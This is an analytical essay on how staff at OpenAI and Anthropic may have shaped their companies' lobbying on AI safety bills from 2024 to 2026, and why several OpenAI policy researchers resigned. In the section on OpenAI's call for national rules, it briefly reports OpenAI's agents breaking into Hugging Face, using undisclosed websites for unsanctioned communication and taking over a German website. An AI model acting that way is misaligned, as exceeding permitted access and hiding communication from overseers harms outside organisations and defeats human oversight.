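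The evidence for cover is also mixed. The letters from the two former and 15 current OpenAI employees made it harder to believe that the company spoke for its safety-minded staff. An official who had read them had little reason to trust Kwon's arguments more because OpenAI employed such people.

The worry that safety-motivated staff lend their employer cover is more plausible for Anthropic, because it had a reputation for caring about safety and legislators adopted its most important request. But Anthropic also offered a major developer's support in exchange for specific changes, and Wiener might have accepted a similar offer from Meta. We can't tell from his decision to amend the bill whether he trusted Anthropic's judgement or simply wanted its support.

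The letters also don't show whether safety-motivated staff shaped the requests or agreed with them. They include the company's position and a signature, but not who wrote each request, who objected, or what the company told legislators in private. Dempsey may have argued for milder requests and lost, or he may have written and believed in all of them. Olah's signature in September doesn't settle the matter, because he was endorsing the amended bill and may have approved of the July requests too. There are rumours on internet forums that employees pushed Anthropic's leadership towards supporting the bill, but they rest on unnamed sources and other people dispute them.

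Wiener and his aides could clear up part of this. They know which requests Anthropic pressed hardest in meetings, which it was willing to drop, and whether they would have agreed to the same change to pre-harm enforcement if OpenAI alone had asked for it.

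## Did company positions change after SB 1047, and did staff change them?

Scott Wiener tried again in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law. By late 2026 New York and Illinois had similar laws, and OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had come to support requirements they had earlier opposed or criticised. Some of this support was easy to give, because it came after a law had passed or after legislators had written the bill more to the companies' liking. In other cases the companies really did change their positions, and employees had complained before at least one of those changes.

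### SB 53 and the fight over state laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, while legislators could still vote it down. The bill required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to summarise their risk assessments before deploying powerful new models, and to pay fines if they broke their own commitments. Anthropic (2025) contrasted these disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

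SB 53 did roughly what Anthropic had asked for in its first letter on SB 1047, including the 15-day deadline for reporting a safety incident, so endorsing it was largely consistent with the company's earlier position. But Anthropic had changed its position on whistleblowers, since the bill protected employees who warned of specific and substantial dangers to the public, even if their company had followed its own safety plan.

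Amodei later stressed that Anthropic supported SB 53 only after legislators had exempted all but the biggest companies, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

OpenAI was much less supportive of state laws. In March 2025, Axios (2025) reported that leading AI companies had stopped calling for regulation and were talking about growth and beating China. OpenAI's proposals to the White House that week (Lehane, 2025) open with a quotation from President Trump about America's "global dominance" in AI. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wanted Congress, not the states, to write any rules, and it opposed SB 53.

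In 2025 the argument in Washington was about pre-emption, or using federal law to override state law. A budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

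### New York, Illinois and the turn of 2026

New York's RAISE Act, written by state assembly member Alex Bores, is similar in scope to SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws as rules about transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly criticised the bill in 2025. In June 2026, though, the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* described Anthropic as supporting the efforts of states such as New York. That month, OpenAI also listed RAISE among the state laws it supported.

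Illinois's SB 315 requires more of the largest developers. According to a news report reposted by SoylentNews, they must publish safety plans and yearly summaries of tests by independent outsiders, and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if deaths may be imminent. Both companies endorsed the bill before it passed in May, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

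This meant Anthropic was accepting the 72-hour deadline it had tried to lengthen in 2024. It was a bigger step for OpenAI because that spring the company had supported SB 3444, the Illinois bill to limit AI companies' liability for catastrophes.

On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), he asked Congress for common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, and for a law before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of them.

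| Measure | Stated positions | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Anthropic opposed it; OpenAI preferred federal rules to state ones | 2025 | Senate removed it, July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed it | September 2025 | Became law, September 2025 |
| | OpenAI opposed it, later supported it, then asked for a stronger version | 2025; June 2026; August 2026 | |
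| New York RAISE Act | Anthropic's Clark criticised it; the company later supported New York's efforts | 2025; by June 2026 | Became law |
| | OpenAI supported it | By June 2026 | |
| Illinois SB 315 | Both endorsed it | By May 2026 | Signed, July 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | OpenAI endorsed both | 9 September 2026 | Signed the same day |
| Mandatory national rules | OpenAI called for them | 9 September 2026 | No law by the end of November |

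The two California bills in the table show how little an endorsement can mean. The legislature had already passed them, and Newsom signed both on the day OpenAI announced its support, as The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports. So OpenAI had almost no chance of affecting the result. SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria for recognising organisations that can assess AI risks, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). It doesn't oblige developers to hire an auditor. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, but the audits it covers don't have to come from someone on the register until 2029.

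The call for national rules could also lead to federal law overriding state laws, which many safety advocates would dislike. In its June agenda, OpenAI said it would support this for state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework existed. In September, Lehane neither repeated nor withdrew that position, but he wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". A strong federal law could improve on the state laws it replaced, but a weak one would undo laws OpenAI says it supports.

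### Where the political money went

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for a campaign against the kind of state law his company now supports. He and his wife gave $25 million to the network Leading the Future. The network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to Pigman (2026) in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*. About $100 million of its money has come from sources tied to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

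The network backs candidates of either party who want a single national approach to AI. Its advertisements are seldom about AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explains that the network copied this method from the cryptocurrency industry, whose committees ran advertisements in 2024 about whatever voters already cared about.

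In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety rules and does not have to name its donors. The company said it donated because "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing such rules.

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who was running for Congress and lost in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked their spending through campaign finance records. According to Sledge's figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. That spending and his loss would probably matter more to a state legislator considering sponsoring the next safety bill than any company's policy agenda.

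OpenAI tried to distance itself from the network on 1 June. It wrote that it had not given money to any super PAC, that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations", and that no outside group spoke for it.

Nathan Leamer, who heads Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the network, had already named OpenAI as one of his funders. He later told Transformer that the corporate funders "all have a say" but that they dealt directly with the two men who run Leading the Future. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had chosen Josh Vlasto, one of those two men. Neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked.

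Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman. OpenAI and the network both deny the company paid anything, and OpenAI says Lehane is no longer involved. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies and individuals that together gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups. That total combines donations from companies and their executives, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI itself paid. Leamer's remarks are better evidence that people inside the network saw OpenAI as a backer whose wishes mattered.

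Later events fit that reading but don't prove it. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon after OpenAI did, once the bill had passed, and Leading the Future endorsed RAISE after spending millions against the man who wrote it. A year earlier, the two groups had run a $10 million campaign for federal pre-emption. Andreessen Horowitz's influence doesn't easily explain the shift, since another group it backs opposed both bills. The network may have followed OpenAI, or its strategists may have noticed for themselves that voters disliked its message.

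Anthropic's political spending is at least consistent with what it asks of legislators. But a company that helps elect the people who will regulate it has a conflict of interest, even if it wants strict rules. The other donors to Public First Action, which Anthropic funds, are anonymous. An employee who tells a congressional aide that Anthropic only wants good policy now speaks for a large political donor.

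### The charge that Anthropic weakens safety laws

Mikhail Samin, who wants AI companies to stop advancing general capabilities, accuses Anthropic of lobbying against strong regulation while claiming to support it. He cites public documents and unnamed sources.

Samin's best documented charge concerns Clark's claim that RAISE's multi-million dollar fines for minor, technical violations posed "a real risk to smaller companies". Samin points out that the bill covered only companies that spent over $100 million on computing power to train a model. Someone made the same point in a public reply to Clark at the time, adding that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Clark's statement is very hard to defend. Samin says Clark must have known it was false, but the text of the bill can't show what Clark knew.

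Samin says Anthropic opposed any enforcement under SB 1047 before harm occurred, even against companies that broke their own safety plans, and wanted to remove the bill's whistleblower protections. Anthropic's July 2024 letter contradicts both claims. In it, Anthropic proposed keeping penalties for companies that ignored their plans and narrowing the whistleblower protections rather than removing them.

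He also says that Anthropic tried to kill the bill by proposing amendments that fell within the remit of every committee in the legislature, which would have given each one a chance to stop it. The physicist Max Tegmark called this "a cynical procedural move". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety and away from approaches that could not adapt as the technology changed. Anthropic may have foreseen the procedural effect without wanting it. The amendments alone don't show what Anthropic intended, since a company sincerely trying to fix a long bill would also propose many changes.

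The remaining charges depend on unnamed sources. Samin writes that European officials and nonprofit staff heard Anthropic representatives argue in private against making safety plans compulsory, using the same talking points as OpenAI. He says that in May 2025 someone warned members of Anthropic's board that the company planned to help weaken or kill the EU's code of practice for advanced models. He also says that in December 2024 Clark pressed Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, to override state AI laws.

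A warning to the board shows that somebody was worried, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic had such a plan. The claim about Obernolte is plausible, because Anthropic openly preferred federal rules even when it endorsed SB 53. But the public record doesn't show Anthropic asking Congress to cancel state laws before a federal law exists.

Another critic says a few people in Washington and the EU told him that Anthropic and other companies were more hostile to regulation in private than in public. He asked his sources to say on the record what Anthropic had said in a particular meeting, but they declined. Someone replying to him had heard similar things, and also that Anthropic used its standing as a "safety" company to sway others who worry about AI. If true, this would be a case of cover. But these people may all have heard it from the same few sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence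 than it seems.

Officials have good reasons not to be quoted criticising a company they deal with, so their silence isn't evidence that the claims are false. They could still resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the written comments companies send them.

One claim in Samin's account of 2024 favours the defenders of safety-motivated staff. Again citing unnamed sources, he says Anthropic's leaders first told employees that a "patchwork" of state laws would be terrible, but the company softened its opposition after staff pushed back. In his view, internal pressure is the only reason Anthropic did better than its rivals on SB 1047. If he is right, employees had considerable influence, and the company still got credit for a position it had resisted.

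### The charge that Anthropic wants too much regulation

In October 2025, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Clark had compared AI to a mysterious creature that people must learn to understand.

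Amodei replied by listing ways Anthropic had worked with the administration and pointing to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. That exemption is a good answer to Sacks's claim about start-ups. According to 404 Media, only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety protocols under the law, so a new company would pay nothing to comply. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, also defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys".

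Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is more credible if it is narrowed to the claim that safety laws could give Anthropic a commercial advantage. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said that SB 315 mirrors safety tests that leading companies already do voluntarily. A rule that costs Anthropic almost nothing could cost a less careful competitor a great deal, provided the competitor is big enough for the law to cover it. But a safety law is supposed to make careless developers behave like careful ones. To show capture, Sacks would need an example of a rule that burdens competitors without reducing risk.

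Sacks and Samin could both be partly right. A company might oppose rules that would make it change and support rules that would make its competitors change. Anthropic's conduct between 2024 and 2025 fits this fairly well, but its support for SB 315 in 2026 fits less well, because that law shortened the reporting deadline for everyone, including Anthropic.

### Why OpenAI changed sides in Illinois

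OpenAI employees complained about SB 3444 before the company dropped it, so this case has the strongest evidence that staff asked for a change first. Transformer's account of staff raising concerns with Lehane's team relies on one unnamed employee, but colleagues' public comments on OpenAI's political activity leave little doubt that some staff were unhappy.

However, staff objected to OpenAI seeking protection from lawsuits under SB 3444, and there is no sign that they asked for the yearly outside testing in the other bill. SB 3444 was also unlikely to pass, so OpenAI was giving up very little.

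Safety incidents can't explain the change. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, in July, two months after OpenAI endorsed SB 315. Public opinion probably contributed. The Pew Research Center had found that 58% of American adults feared the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. But voters had been uneasy for some time, so their unease alone doesn't explain why OpenAI endorsed the bill in May.

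Laws already passed elsewhere explain more. Lehane told Wired that OpenAI was pushing similar laws in other states, apparently to avoid a patchwork of different ones. An invented example shows why a company might do this even if it would prefer no law at all. Suppose it has already built a reporting system for California. A second state that copied California's rules would cost it another $1 million a year, while a state that wrote its own would cost it $6 million. If the company fights all legislation, it expects the state to pass its own version with probability 0.5, so its expected cost is

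0.5 × $6 million = $3 million.

If the company endorses a copy of California's law and the copy is then certain to pass, it pays $1 million, which is $2 million less than if it doesn't endorse the copy. The same company would have had reason to oppose California's law, because complying with the first state's law means paying the whole cost of building the system. OpenAI followed this pattern when it opposed SB 53 and then supported the laws that resembled it.

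But the example doesn't account for the parts of SB 315 that go beyond California's law, especially the independent testing. A company guided only by cost might have asked Illinois to leave that out, as the trade group Chamber of Progress did when it complained of "untested auditors". OpenAI may have accepted the testing because of staff pressure, because it wanted to look better after SB 3444, or because it was confident it would pass.

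Staff probably made OpenAI drop SB 3444 sooner, but it is much less certain that they influenced its choice of SB 315.

### Why OpenAI asked for national rules

The summer's incidents best explain OpenAI's shift in August and September. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This closely matched what had gone wrong, and general public anxiety or commercial calculation would be unlikely to produce such a specific request.

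Just before Lehane's essay, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication. The agents had also taken over a German website, and company officials had known about it for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI needed to show that it took the problem seriously.

Lehane himself attributed the new position to a recent jump in what AI models could do. He cited OpenAI's new Astra model, early evidence that AI was speeding up research, and an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for "extreme caution". This is a rare case of a policy document naming an insider whose argument came before the company's new position, and it is some evidence of influence from the technical side. But Pachocki is an executive, not an employee petitioning executives, and Lehane may have cited the essay because it supported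 what he already planned to do.

Reporting on the revolt by OpenAI's researchers also credits them with moving the company towards working with state legislators. That reporting came out in October, after the change, and doesn't identify any request for national rules before the September essay. Staff may well have pushed for such rules, but the public record doesn't show that they did.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want a federal law. It was preparing to go public, and investors may prefer one known set of rules to a series of state laws and scandals. Lehane wanted the requirements to apply to only a few well-resourced developers, which makes it hard to argue, as critics close to the White House do, that the aim is to burden small competitors.

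An election was also two months away. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. OpenAI couldn't have known that figure in September, but it could see sentiment turning. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes the same change of approach in the company's negotiations over a chatbot law named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT.

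OpenAI had all these motives for the same decision, so it's difficult to tell how much each one contributed. Without the incidents, it would probably still have kept supporting state laws like California's, but it's hard to see why it would have asked for new duties to monitor models in training. If no employee had complained, it would still have faced the incidents, the investors and the voters.

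### Why Anthropic accepted deadlines and audits

Anthropic's position changed less, and the change was partly a return to an older position. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that the law should require testing and auditing. By 2025, when he argued against the ban on state laws, he wanted those laws to be "narrowly focused on transparency". In 2026 Anthropic supported independent testing in Illinois. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that it also disagreed with the other two companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make developers hire outside evaluators every four months, presumably because Anthropic was more willing to accept it. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI also supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation.

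Anthropic's position on the 72-hour deadline is easy to explain, because New York's bill already contained one and Anthropic would have to build a system for fast reporting whatever Illinois did. Its position on audits is harder to explain this way. Anthropic had a commercial motive, because it could expect to do well in them, and a safety motive, because models had become much more capable since 2024. The incidents at Anthropic itself came to light only in July, too late to affect its position on SB 315.

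No named employee has described asking for either change. Samin's sources describe staff pressure over SB 1047, but not over audits or deadlines two years later. Anthropic's executives may have wanted both changes themselves, in which case its policy staff deserve some credit for the details but little for the decision to change position.

At OpenAI, the staff who objected took their complaints to the global affairs team. Members of that team may have agreed and privately argued for the same changes. But in every documented case where employees asked for something before the company did it, they had to persuade the policy team.

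### A harder test

Companies could have taken most of the positions in the table out of self-interest, so these positions reveal little about staff influence. A position against a company's interests would be more informative, and Congress may soon require companies to take one. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

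Trahan's version has a better chance than it would have had a year earlier because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In September, OpenAI endorsed a plan to require outside reviews of AI systems (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Trahan's version would give the company national rules but leave stricter state laws in force, which is less than it asked for in June. OpenAI has a commercial interest in opposing the clause that preserves those state laws. If it supports the clause anyway, and employees can show that they asked it to beforehand, that will be much better evidence of their influence than anything that happened in Illinois.

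## Why did OpenAI's policy and governance researchers leave in 2024?

People who resign can usually describe internal arguments more freely than colleagues who stay. At least five people left OpenAI's policy and governance work between April and the end of 2024, and all of them gave public reasons, citing limits on research, lost trust or a team's closure. None said at the time that they were leaving because of OpenAI's lobbying.

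### Who left, and what they said

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He worked on the governance team, according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, though the press often calls him a safety researcher. He writes in his profile on the forum LessWrong, *Daniel Kokotajlo*, that he quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". OpenAI defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

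Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on 14 May and announced her resignation on 22 May, according to Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024). In the announcement, quoted by The Mainstream, she thanked her manager, Miles Brundage. She had resigned a few hours before hearing that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were also leaving. They led Superalignment, a technical team working on how to control future systems far more capable than people, which OpenAI closed that month. Leike said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Many other technical safety researchers left during the year.

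Krueger shared their concerns and also wanted better decision-making, accountability and transparency, and more effort to limit harm to equality, rights and the environment. She warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, took this to mean that OpenAI was dividing its own ethics, safety and governance teams. Krueger wrote only about "tech companies in general", but she is unlikely to have raised the subject in a resignation notice if she thought OpenAI was an exception.

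Brundage, who advised executives and the board on preparing for AGI, announced his resignation on 23 October and left two days later. Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who reported to him, followed in November. Ngo had been at OpenAI since 2021, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. In a message quoted by Data Center Dynamics, he told colleagues that there was "no single main driver" of his decision, and that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world. He also wrote that he and others had gradually realised how hard it was to help make AGI "go well". He might have found that just as hard anywhere else, so it isn't necessarily a complaint about OpenAI.

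Rosie Campbell left late in the year. According to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, she had led the Policy Frontiers team and worked closely with Brundage. She told colleagues that, with him gone and his team dissolved, she couldn't see a place at OpenAI for the work she wanted to do.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
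| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | April 2024 | Lost trust that the company would behave responsibly |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy research | Gave notice in May 2024 | Weak accountability, transparency and decision-making |
| Miles Brundage | Led policy research, then advised on AGI | October 2024 | Publication limits, independence, more useful work outside |
| Richard Ngo | Governance research | November 2024 | Less trust in the value of his work, and the difficulty of making AGI go well |
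| Rosie Campbell | Led the Policy Frontiers team | Late 2024 | Team dissolved, more useful work outside |

All five had research or advisory jobs. None of them had the job of presenting the company's case to governments, as Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane did, so the experience of these five may be weak evidence of what happens to safety-motivated staff who do that work.

Kokotajlo and Krueger also resigned before OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August. Brundage, Ngo and Campbell left afterwards but didn't give the company's opposition as a reason. Kokotajlo later told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the opposition was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He described an effort at OpenAI and across the industry to study the long-term risks of AGI and get companies to commit to precautions at dangerous thresholds. Those commitments would serve as a template for law.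 If that was the plan, staff could have done their part and still failed, because it also depended on executives accepting such a law once someone wrote it.

### Brundage's account

Of the five, Brundage gives the fullest explanation, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI. He joined its policy team as a research scientist, later ran policy research, and ended as senior adviser for AGI readiness. He credits his teams with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model behave dangerously. He says they also led the work on its first several system cards, which describe a new model's risks and how the company tested it, and published research on the social effects of language models, the regulation of advanced AI and the control of computing power.

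This is Brundage's own assessment, but all of it is plausible, and some of what he lists probably affected later law. A rule like SB 53's on risk summaries is easier to pass when companies already publish something similar. But he doesn't list any change in what OpenAI asked of governments.

One of his reasons for leaving was that the job kept him from research he thought important. He didn't have time for some of it. He also couldn't publish on every subject he cared about, because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but he wrote that the constraints had "become too much" for him.

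He also wanted to be more independent. He found it hard to be impartial about people he worked with every day, and he accepted that outsiders are right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest in them. He added that warnings about how fast AI is improving are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry".

Brundage had years of experience dealing with officials, so his impression is some evidence that they discount what company staff tell them. That would limit both the cover those staff lend their employers and the good they do by informing officials. But he was describing warnings about the pace of progress. An official who dismisses those as marketing might still believe the same person when she says that a clause in a bill is unworkable, because a company gains less publicity from saying so.

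His last reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do to prepare for AGI. He thought he could do more from outside to prepare the rest of the world, which included getting governments to regulate OpenAI and its competitors.

Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes a commenter who found this suspicious. The commenter argued that Brundage would surely have new advice in future, so the natural conclusion was that executives weren't listening. That is possible, but an adviser can also run out of useful things to say to people who agree with his diagnosis. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

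Despite all this, Brundage advised most people to take a job at OpenAI if they could. He thought every role there affected the company's culture, which matters more when the law leaves so many decisions to the people inside. He was most enthusiastic about people working on safety and security, or working on products and using their influence to make them safer. He was less enthusiastic about his own field, writing that policy research is better done outside the company more often than safety and security work is. He added that OpenAI still needs some people inside "pushing for good policy stances". Quoting only this last remark would overstate his support for joining a policy team.

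It is hard to know how frank he was. Sam Altman commented on drafts of the post, as did Jason Kwon, who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 two months earlier. OpenAI had also offered to fund his next project. His praise therefore deserves some caution, but his criticism is more credible because the people with most reason to object had seen it.

Obsolete suggests another reason to resign politely. Public criticism puts pressure on a company, but it also discourages other safety-minded people from joining. Discouraging them does no harm if management will never change, but if management might change, keeping quiet could do more good because the next person might succeed. On this argument, a mild resignation letter may mean that the writer was content, or that he had a grievance and still hoped somebody else could fix it.

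In his message to colleagues, which Obsolete transcribed, Brundage also discussed whether staff can speak up. Some had told him they were sad to lose someone willing to raise concerns, as if only certain people could safely do so. He replied that people "almost always" overestimate how much speaking up will hurt them. He could judge how it had affected him, but he was senior and well liked, and a junior analyst might have fared worse. If his colleagues believed that speaking up would hurt them, many would have kept quiet whether or not they were right.

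### Who decided what researchers could publish

A company can have good reasons to review research before releasing it, since a paper might reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. With policy research, another worry is that the company will hold back a paper because legislators might use it to argue for a rule the company dislikes.

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the company's "communications and lobbying wings" had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. A spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial, but did not address who reviewed research or why.

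The claim is important if true, but Goldman's article gives no example of a paper that these departments blocked or changed. Kokotajlo had also left four months earlier, so he may have been relying partly on friends who still worked there. Brundage's complaint two months later makes it more likely that review had become stricter, but it doesn't confirm that lobbyists were behind the change, because he did not say who the reviewers were. The most senior objection on record came from Altman, who had rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024).

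Tom Cunningham, an economist who studied AI's effects on work and the economy, made a more specific complaint when he left a year later, in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relays a Wired report, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Unnamed sources told Wired that at least one other member of the team had left, and that the company had grown more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses.

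OpenAI denied suppressing research, and a spokesperson said it had expanded its economic work. Kwon responded to the concerns in an internal message that Wired saw. He wrote that he didn't want staff to avoid hard subjects, but that OpenAI was an "actor in the world" as well as a research institution, and people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. This could mean that researchers should offer solutions along with bad news, or it could justify delaying the bad news until the company has a solution it likes. The sources' claims about caution are unproven, but Kwon's message shows that staff had raised the problem and that a senior executive thought it needed an answer.

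OpenAI's reporting lines are another reason for concern. The economics team was part of Brundage's group until October 2024, when OpenAI moved it under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. By late 2025 Chatterji reported to Lehane, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. The executive in charge of making OpenAI's case to governments was therefore also responsible for research that governments might use against the company. Anthropic did roughly the opposite in March 2026, when it separated its research on AI's effects from its public policy team.

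Selective publication could mislead legislators without Lehane falsifying anything. Suppose a team studies ten questions, and five of the findings are favourable to the company and five are unfavourable. If the company publishes all five favourable findings and only one unfavourable one, a legislator may conclude that the evidence is mostly reassuring when it is evenly split. The economists' good reputation makes this worse, because each paper is accurate and he has every reason to trust it.

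OpenAI has since offered to support outside research on AI's economic effects through its Economic Research Exchange, which took applications until July 2026. OpenAI says it judges proposals partly on rigour and on whether they can supply credible outside evidence. It also judges them on fit with its own priorities, so it still influences which questions get answered.

### The teams that closed

OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Besides moving the economists, it spread the remaining staff across other teams and gave some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam.

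It isn't clear whether Brundage left because his role was shrinking or whether the team closed because he left. Meyer reports that his job had narrowed over the years, from safety testing and current governance questions to AGI alone, as the company hired experienced political staff such as Makanju and Lehane. Meyer speculates that losing the economists to Chatterji finally led him to leave. Brundage's post doesn't support that, since he describes the transfer without complaint. But if Meyer is right about the narrowing, the person who led OpenAI's policy research had lost influence to people hired for their political skill, possibly without anyone intending to sideline him.

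Elon Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness in May 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. She testified that members of the closed teams could look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but she didn't see any doing the work she wanted to do, Piedmont Exedra reports. She also said the company would have difficulty achieving its mission without that work. Her account matches what she had told colleagues in 2024, before she had any part in a lawsuit. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but it did not have to decide whether closing her team was wise.

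Mission Alignment didn't last long either. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed it and moved its seven employees elsewhere, and that Achiam had become the company's "chief futurist". Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned the same month over advertising in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Altman had created it to promote the company's mission, not to do technical research on controlling AI.

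OpenAI has a reasonable argument for spreading safety-motivated staff across the company. When it merged its safety and research teams in mid-2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work would have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. The interviews with ethics staff at other technology companies partly support him, because those staff had the most success when product teams consulted them early.

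Critics answer that a safety team inside a research department has less power to delay a product. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a familiar industry pattern in which a company breaks up a team that has become critical of it and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. Policy research seems especially easy to lose this way. A safety engineer who joins a product team can still test the product, but a researcher who studied whether the company is ready for AGI may find that nobody on her new team needs that work.

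### What they did outside, and what OpenAI lost

Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of the leading AI companies. This follows from his resignation post, in which he said he wanted to work out how companies could prove they were being safe without giving away valuable secrets. Illinois has since required outside testing and OpenAI has endorsed independent assessments, but many other people were asking for these changes, so they are weak evidence of his influence. He can now, however, criticise a company's safety testing without asking its permission to publish.

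Kokotajlo gained more from his freedom. In April 2025 his AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems become better than humans at everything around the end of 2027. By that November his own median estimate for AGI had moved to the 2030s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. OpenAI would surely not have published a scenario like this or let him publicly revise the forecast. As an employee, he would also have found it much harder to write his letter with William Saunders supporting SB 1047.

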